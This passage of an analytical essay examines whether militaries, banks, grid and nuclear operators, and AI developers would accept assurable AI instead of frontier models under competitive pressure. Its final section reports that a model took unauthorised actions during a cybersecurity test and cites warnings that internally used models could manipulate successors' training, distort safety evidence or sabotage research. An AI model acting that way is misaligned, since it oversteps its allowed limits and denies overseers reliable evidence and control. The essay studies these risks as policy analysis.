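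Human approval is a safeguard only if people sometimes say no. The Brennan Center warns that officers who should check AI-generated targets independently may become too willing to accept them. The Pentagon revised the military's targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists who read the unpublished text found that it foresees a smaller role for people, with AI starting actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

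The doctrine describes a possible future and also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Still, its reasoning is what the competitive objection predicts.

Critics have linked AI to an American strike in the Iran war that hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Newsweek wrote in November 2026 that press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company that runs Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the strike can't yet be cited as evidence that an unassured model caused mass deaths.

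If outdated intelligence was the main cause, an assured system might have made the same mistake. A proof that software will strike only military buildings does not protect a school that its database lists as a military building. The victims of the strike were Iranian children, and the force that chose the target suffered no comparable loss. An armed force therefore has less self-interested reason to demand assurance for targeting software than for a missile that might shoot down its own aircraft.

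### What outsiders know about China

American officials often justify speed by pointing to China, but there is little public evidence about how China's armed forces use AI. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* describes a parade in Beijing in September 2025 where President Xi Jinping showed off new weapons. The autonomous drones on display caused alarm in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. A parade can show that the aircraft exist, but not how well their software works, what tests it passed or how much freedom commanders would give it.

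*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence experts also worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. The articles are not official policy, and most predate the current generation of frontier models. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that China would field whatever it could build, however unreliable.

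China's official position on autonomous weapons places few limits on its armed forces. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed included being impossible to stop once started and being able to expand their own abilities by learning. A drone that chose its own targets might therefore be acceptable if it had an off switch. China has published no detailed equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't compare its testing rules with American ones.

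US experts put China perhaps six months behind in frontier models, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and some Chinese officials have privately discussed arms control for AI. A country that is slightly behind could gain from a carve-out that stopped its rival from using a better model. But it would need a way to confirm that the rival was complying, which is difficult for states to do with software.

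### Nuclear weapons and human control

The strongest evidence that rival powers could accept a restriction concerns nuclear weapons. Some of the statements exist in writing, while others rest on what officials or journalists have said:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States will keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions (2022) | Published US policy, the Nuclear Posture Review |
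| Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024) | Both governments' written accounts of the meeting |
| Future war may require completely autonomous systems (US targeting doctrine, April 2026) | An unpublished text that Bloomberg journalists read |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November 2026) | China's account of Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen |
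| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | A remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the same talks |

The last statement would matter most for ordinary weapons, but it has the weakest support. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". The 2024 statement is firmer but narrower. It is not a treaty, and it includes no inspections and no definition of control.

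Keeping a human in charge also does not provide assurance, because a president could make the final decision personally and still rely on a false warning from an unassured model. The 2022 American policy partly addresses this danger by also requiring human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision. A carve-out would go further and require evidence that the warning system stays within a stated limit of risk.

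Nuclear powers have good reason to accept such a rule. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it gains little from letting a machine launch faster, and a mistaken launch could lead to the country's own destruction. In the two-player contest, gV is therefore small and pD is enormous, so complying is the better choice even if the rival defects.

The calculation changes if a government fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 1980s, this fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after the leadership had died. Even then, its designers reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

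Armed forces would probably reject a weaker assured system for cyber operations unless they were confident that their rivals had accepted one too. A slightly better model may find a flaw that a rival's model misses, and a failed intrusion rarely kills anyone on the attacker's side. Confidence about rivals would also be hard to get, because outsiders can't easily see which model an agency used. Armed forces have more reason to accept a weaker assured system for drones that fly alongside their own aircraft, but they could change their minds if an enemy's faster drones began to win.

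## Would banks and infrastructure operators accept one?

Banks and infrastructure operators already keep frontier models away from most direct control of money and equipment. But they do this mainly by having people approve what the models suggest, and only sometimes by requiring systems that outsiders can check.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such caution is normal. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on their list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals. These include predicting crime, insurance claims and the mistreatment of children. Most use decades-old statistics, mainly regression, which combines a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods are rare, and none of the uses involves transformers, the type of neural network behind today's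 frontier models.

Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate every situation in which a complicated model will be used. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis.

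The list is a weak test of the competitive objection because it covers decisions about individuals and leaves out trading and power grids. Rudin's work also suggests that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on this kind of data, in which case a lender gives up little accuracy by keeping its regression. American lenders also have a legal incentive to keep it, since they must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision.

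### What banks let AI do

Frontier models have since spread quickly through finance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Firms reported using generative AI and agents more widely than supervised learning, the family of methods that includes regression. However, four of the five most common uses were in the back office. A bank can use a frontier model to write its software and still use regression to decide which loans to approve.

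The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked more directly about control in a survey published in October 2026, which drew responses from 196 firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered every question. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% expected agents to approve decisions about customers, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

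These figures cover only the firms that replied, and give a small insurer the same weight as a giant bank. The ten largest users had 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important to their business, so one or two exceptions among them could matter a lot. A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gives a different impression. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Both results could be right, because an agent that files documents without asking has some autonomy. The British question about trades and payments is closer to what a carve-out would cover.

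Large trading firms seem just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. This presumably refers to AI agents and language models, because ordinary programs have long placed most orders on the big stock exchanges. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders, who have a personal stake in the question, said they would keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

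In the fastest trading, using a frontier model would also put a firm at a disadvantage, because a language model typically needs a large fraction of a second to answer, while high-frequency traders react in millionths of a second. Frontier models are more useful for research and advice, where firms do use them. J.P. Morgan's asset management arm told WTOP News (*6 Top Investment Firms Using AI for Asset Management*, 2026) that AI can improve its research, risk analysis, portfolio construction and trading when combined with professional judgement.

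The pressure to give AI more control is growing, though. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells AI to banks, told PYMNTS (*FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026) that the competitive advantage is speed, such as answering a small business's loan application in five minutes instead of 14 days. He has a product to sell, but borrowers probably do prefer a fast answer. A lender could get much of that speed by having a frontier model read the documents and a simple, checkable model make the decision.

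Banks would find a weaker system hardest to accept in cyber defence, because attackers can use whatever model they like. In the British survey, 80% of respondents expected frontier models' hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, and many planned to defend themselves with AI. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that the Bank of England couldn't tell whether better AI would favour attackers or defenders, but expected banks to need more frequent software updates. A defensive tool that took a year to assure could be badly out of date by the time a bank could use it. Still, a bank can use a frontier model to find flaws without letting it install the fixes.

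Human approval may not remain the main safeguard. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check every action an AI agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. The FCA's *Mills Review* also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The restraint of 2026 could therefore be an early stage of adoption rather than a lasting preference for safer systems.

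### How supervisors check a bank's model

American bank supervisors have a well-developed method for deciding whether a model deserves trust. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to keep a list of their models and to validate each one, which involved:

- examining the design, the assumptions and the data
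- comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened
- monitoring the model in use, in case markets or customers changed.

Reviewers had to be independent of the model's developers, expert enough to find its faults and senior enough to get them fixed. Supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge".

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default. If defaults were independent, the expected number would be 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. A result of 260 would be more than four standard deviations too high, and validators would look for the cause. In practice, they allow for more variation because loans tend to default together in a recession. A frontier model that writes a memo about a borrower makes no single prediction that validators can score this way.

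On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The method is broadly the same, but the new version is intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. In another example of a waiver, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, preferably with tighter limits.

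A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the most detailed advice applies to the models that supervisors already understand best. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general duties, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about them. An American bank can therefore use its own judgement where there is no specific rule, whereas in aviation the lack of a rule keeps neural networks out.

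Banks doubt that the old way of validating models can cover frontier AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms at its late 2025 discussions said understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer a workable basis for validating the most complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around the whole system. They were asking supervisors to accept different evidence rather than asking for weaker models.

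Much of that evidence would have to come from suppliers. In the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances for the most important systems they had bought. A vendor's promise counts as assurance in the sense used here only if someone outside the company can check it.

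### A cap on the rewards of a clever model

International banking rules instead limit what a bank can gain from its own models. Banks must hold capital, mostly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The amount depends on their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Supervisors let some large banks calculate the weights with their own models, and lower weights let a bank lend more with the same capital.

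In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international standards, compared how banks rated the same borrowers. The differences could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. In 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor" of 72.5%:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5% of the standard figure

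Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, and the bank needs capital equal to 10% of them, or $10 billion. If its own model puts them at $50 billion, it would need only $5 billion without the floor. With the floor, it needs $7.25 billion, so using its own model can save it at most $2.75 billion.

Most safety rules try to detect defection and punish it. The floor instead reduces the reward itself, which is gV in the two-player contest. This is attractive because supervisors don't have to understand the model, but it works only where they control the reward. They can decide how much capital a model saves, but not how much profit it makes in the market or how many missiles it stops.

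Competition between countries has weakened even this rule. Another part of the Basel package, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, sets stricter requirements for trading risk and for the models that measure it. The European Union was due to apply it from January 2025, but the European Commission postponed it to January 2026 and then, in June 2025, to January 2027. Both times, the Commission argued that European banks would be at a disadvantage while the United States and others had not settled their own rules.

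Britain delayed its version of the package to January 2027, also citing uncertainty about American plans. American regulators had published a proposal in 2023 but promised to rewrite it after fierce opposition from banks. In February 2025, Canada froze its output floor at 67.5% until further notice, which lets a bank save up to 32.5% rather than 27.5% by using its own models.

These delays are good evidence for a version of the competitive objection in which the regulators hesitate. Each feared binding its own banks before others bound theirs. But the European Union applied most of the package on time, and Canada left its floor unchanged, so the pressure delayed the rules but did not stop them.

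### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A trading firm also has a selfish reason to be careful. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the server that was missed, the switch turned the old function back on, and it kept sending orders without registering that they had already gone through.

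Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those run the old function too. Investors rescued Knight within a week in return for most of the company, and it merged with a rival the next year.

Knight's software was not AI, but the incident shows what happens when the user bears the damage. Suppose a firm could save $5 million a year by skipping safety checks that help prevent a $460 million loss. Skipping them would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of that loss by less than about 1.1 percentage points a year. Most firms would find it hard to be confident of that.

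Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so a firm's incentive to avoid accidents weakens once losses exceed that amount. If a bank with $50 billion of capital lost $200 billion, its creditors or the government would bear the other $150 billion. Self-interest therefore protects the public best from accidents that are large for the firm but small for the financial system.

Knight had also fallen short of a rule designed to prevent such an accident. Since 2011, American brokers have needed automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million, far less than it had already lost. A limit like this is a small example of an assured guard. It can be simple enough to check thoroughly, and it works the same way whether a person, an old program or a frontier model sends the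 order. Firms give up little in ordinary trading by adopting one, so they should find this kind of carve-out fairly easy to accept.

Breeden has warned that many AI traders could make a crash worse by reacting in the same way, which one firm's limits can't prevent. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank of England is studying this danger with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. They are considering switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. In a similar step, regulators introduced new pauses in trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes.

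### Power grids and nuclear plants

The competitive objection should be weakest for infrastructure. Most grid operators have a monopoly in their area, so they don't lose customers when a neighboring operator uses a better model. They still face cost pressures and staff shortages, and much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. In August 2003, a fault in an Ohio utility's alarm software left its operators unaware that lines were failing. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

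The clearest current advice on AI comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies in seven countries and led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because, they said, it can be unreliable and invent information. They also advised operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved.

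They did not object to all machine learning. The agencies divide an industrial site into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business computers at the top:

| Level | What it contains | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, valves and local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2–3 | Supervision of a process or a whole site | Predictive models that warn of faults or suggest maintenance |
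| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

This is close to a carve-out based on where a system runs. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. They also want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The NSA, whose AI security centre was a co-author, later tested Mythos for cyber operations. That was not necessarily inconsistent, because hacking, unlike running a waterworks, is a contest.

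The advice isn't binding, and operators could go against it by accident because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, sometimes with an internet connection. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators turn them off.

Binding rules exist, but they were mostly written with ordinary software in mind. Mandatory cybersecurity standards require North American grid operators to test and record changes to important control systems, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. These standards would make it awkward to replace a model every month, but they don't require proof that a model is safe.

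Nuclear rules are stricter. An American plant has long needed the regulator's approval for any change that could make safety equipment fail in a way its safety analysis had not considered. It would be very hard to show that a language model could not cause such a failure. Even conventional digital technology took decades to get through this approval process. Oconee, in South Carolina, became the first American plant to switch fully to digital reactor protection in 2011. Plants can adopt generative AI much faster for paperwork. In 2024, California's Diablo Canyon began installing a system to search its technical documents.

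Google has shown how AI can control equipment within firm limits. In 2018 it let a neural network run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the network proposed new settings, and the site's ordinary control system checked them against the operators' safety limits before carrying them out. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. It deliberately kept the network within a narrow range of conditions, knowing this would give up some further savings, and no rival gained an advantage as a result. The design would suit many industrial uses, although an overheated data centre is much less dangerous than a failing reactor.

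### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI. One part of the category is a list of uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The other part covers AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices and lifts.

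Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A bank could score borrowers with a frontier model that met these requirements, because the Act does not reserve high-risk uses for assurable systems. For most of the listed uses, suppliers check their own compliance.

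The category also differs from high-stakes use as defined here. It includes credit scoring, where an error mostly hurts one person, but not trading, where an error could spread across the financial system. The Act's preamble also exempts models that calculate a bank's capital. For power grids, coverage depends largely on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, software intended only to optimise performance does not have a safety function. A program that schedules power stations to save fuel might fit that description. The Act could still cover it if a malfunction would endanger people, but the supplier might disagree that it does.

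The amending law also postponed the duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

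The official reason for the delay was that Europe wasn't ready. According to recital 40 of the amending law, technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were all behind schedule, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation. The standards were late, since the organisations writing them had been due to finish in April 2025. Recital 21 mentions competitiveness, but as a reason to develop standards for companies that must obey both the AI Act and product safety laws.

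A law's preamble gives lawmakers' own account of their motives, so it isn't conclusive. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, partly to protect Europe's competitiveness. The two motives also overlap, because unclear rules hurt a company more when its foreign rivals don't face them. Even so, missing standards explain this delay better than they explain the delay to the trading rules, where the Commission openly said it was waiting for competitors. If Europe postponed the duties again after the standards were ready, competition would become the more likely reason.

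The delay could encourage some suppliers to rush systems to market before the new date. If a single unit of a system is lawfully on the market by then, the supplier can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A bank's regression model could benefit from this exemption for years, but a frontier model that its developer replaces every few months probably couldn't.

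### Staff who use AI without permission

A bank that bans frontier models from a decision can still end up relying on one through secret use. Several large surveys suggest that many employees use AI tools their employer hasn't approved:

- Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for a 2024 report. Of those who used AI at work, 78% had brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks.
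- Software AG, a German software company, surveyed 6,000 office workers in 2024. Half used AI tools that their employer had not provided, and 46% said they would not give them up even if their employer banned them.
- Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Among employees, 57% admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own, and 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it.
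- Microsoft commissioned a survey of 2,003 British employees in October 2025. It found that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 22% had used them for financial tasks.

Microsoft and Software AG sell business software, so they have an interest in making unapproved tools look like a problem. The surveys also don't distinguish between using AI to polish an email and asking it whether to approve a loan, and none focused on trading desks or control rooms. They show that secret use is common in offices, but not how often it affects high-stakes decisions.

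When many people contribute to a decision, an unapproved model may well influence it even if each person rarely uses one. Suppose 20 people prepare a large loan, and each has a 5% chance of consulting an unapproved model. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even if the bank's approved model works correctly, it might then calculate the loan's risk from a sales forecast that a chatbot made up.

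Employees often do this for convenience, like the Pentagon official who finishes four hours of work in 20 minutes at home. Giving them a good approved tool would remove much of the temptation and leave a record of what they asked. The AI's advice would still shape their decisions, so someone also has to check the facts behind it. The security agencies suggest training industrial operators to compare AI output with other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. A loan officer can't measure a borrower's prospects this way, and may not learn for years that the advice was wrong.

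## Would AI developers give up frontier models in their own research?

AI developers have more reason than banks or power companies to keep using frontier models, because they use them to build the next ones. A developer that stopped would fall behind in the competition its business depends on, and could not easily tell whether its rivals had stopped too. Developers have delayed releases and even training runs for safety reasons, but they have kept using frontier models in research.

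AI research counts as a high-stakes use because a fault in one model can spread to later ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that models used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and distort the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A power company that later installed one of these faulty successors would bring the fault into its own systems.

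### How much of the research AI already does

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Neither number measures how much faster the research goes. A company can produce a lot of code that matters little, and "leads" could mean several things.

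METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a more direct estimate. Its researchers spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

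The uncertainty is large. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tasks behind the estimate also have easily checked answers, so real research may have sped up less.

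Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributes much less. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because a company speeds up less than its employees do. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

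Less is public about other developers. METR (2026) found earlier in the year that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors, which then do the same.

### What a year without AI would cost

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind if it did research without any AI. If the old pace of progress was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the developer would progress at a pace of 1.2 without AI. After a year, it would be where an equally matched rival still using AI was after 7.2 months, which is a gap of nearly five months. The ends of METR's range give a gap of about two to six months.

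That is enough to change which developer leads. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reported. Using an assurable system instead would reduce the loss, since it could presumably still help with some of the work. But the loss will grow if AI keeps contributing more, and METR saw no major obstacle to that in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

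A small lead does not automatically compound. Suppose the ability of each company's models, by some suitable measure, doubles every six months, and one company is three months ahead. Its models will always be about 1.4 times as able as its rival's, because both companies' models improve at the same rate. If the doubling time falls to three months for both, the same lead makes the leader's models twice as able, and at six weeks, four times as able. A short lead therefore becomes decisive only if progress accelerates a great deal, and rivals may catch up sooner by copying the leader's methods.

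Developers can fear this without being sure it will happen. A company that expects rapid acceleration has good reason to think that a few months' delay now could make it lose the whole contest. As in the repeated games described earlier, the threat of later retaliation does little to restrain a player who expects no later rounds.

Outsiders would also find a research carve-out hard to check, because only the developer knows which models its researchers are running, while anyone can test a released model. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos.

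Even METR's visit did not make the evidence public, because Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative. It said the redactions would remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers is serious, because rivals might learn how to do the research from the same records that would show whether a developer was obeying a research carve-out.

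### What safety policies allow when a rival goes ahead

Leading developers publish policies that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, examined these policies. Thirteen organisations had published such a policy by October 2025, and at least six of the policies compared a model's risk with the risk from competitors' models.

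Most of these comparisons were new. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the government. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause. By 2025 all three companies had written rivals into their policies:

| Policy | If a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
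| Anthropic, May 2025 | The company might lower its own required safeguards | It would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company could adjust its safeguards | It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company may adjust its security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security | It calls its security recommendations effective only if the whole field applies them |
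| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company has no commitment to delay | If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from other developers, its board and an independent trust must approve |

OpenAI's clause had the tightest conditions, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could meet them reliably. Developers struggle to measure their own models' abilities, and they know much less about a competitor's safeguards. Each company might also weaken its safeguards by a small amount that seemed harmless by itself, and these reductions could add up to a large one.

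The companies' main justification is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's model. This argument has some force for misuse but very little for AI research, because a model that sabotages its own developer's work adds danger whatever models other companies are using. These risks add up, as they did in the two-player contest.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

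Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also says this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew a safety commitment because it expected rivals to go ahead, before any had forced the choice. This is strong evidence for the competitive objection, although the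 old commitment was weaker than it sounded, since it already allowed lower safeguards if a rival was reckless.

In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

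No such commitment covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, which is the case the competitive objection is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. But if leads usually last only a few months, the company will often be in a close race, where it will have to use its own judgement about whether to pause.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If improvements in computing and algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time.

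Anthropic may already have passed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had passed the early warning threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it has is debatable, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest extended period without much AI help, and METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

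Crossing the threshold calls for stronger security, closer monitoring and, when a published risk report has major redactions, an outside review. Anthropic does not have to stop using the model in research.

### Delayed releases and training

Developers have still given up some speed and revenue for safety. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. However, about 40 organisations had access to the model from April.

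Pausing training is a larger sacrifice because it slows research as well as sales. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August after incidents involving its own models. In terms of the two-player contest, a visible accident raises a company's estimate of p, the chance of another, and makes restraint more attractive.

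On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident. The company had moved pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed one model's full internal deployment, which limited its own staff's use of that model.

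Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company released three other models between September and November. But according to the same article, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

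Competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, but OpenAI did follow Anthropic in agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This depends on people knowing about the practice, so the effect should be weaker for choices that only a company's researchers can see.

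### Keeping a model inside the company

Shelving a model's release does not by itself stop the company's researchers from using it. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company a more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned models than assessments of a single model at release. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments of internal models too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's second framework, which supplements its main policy, contains nothing binding on internal use.

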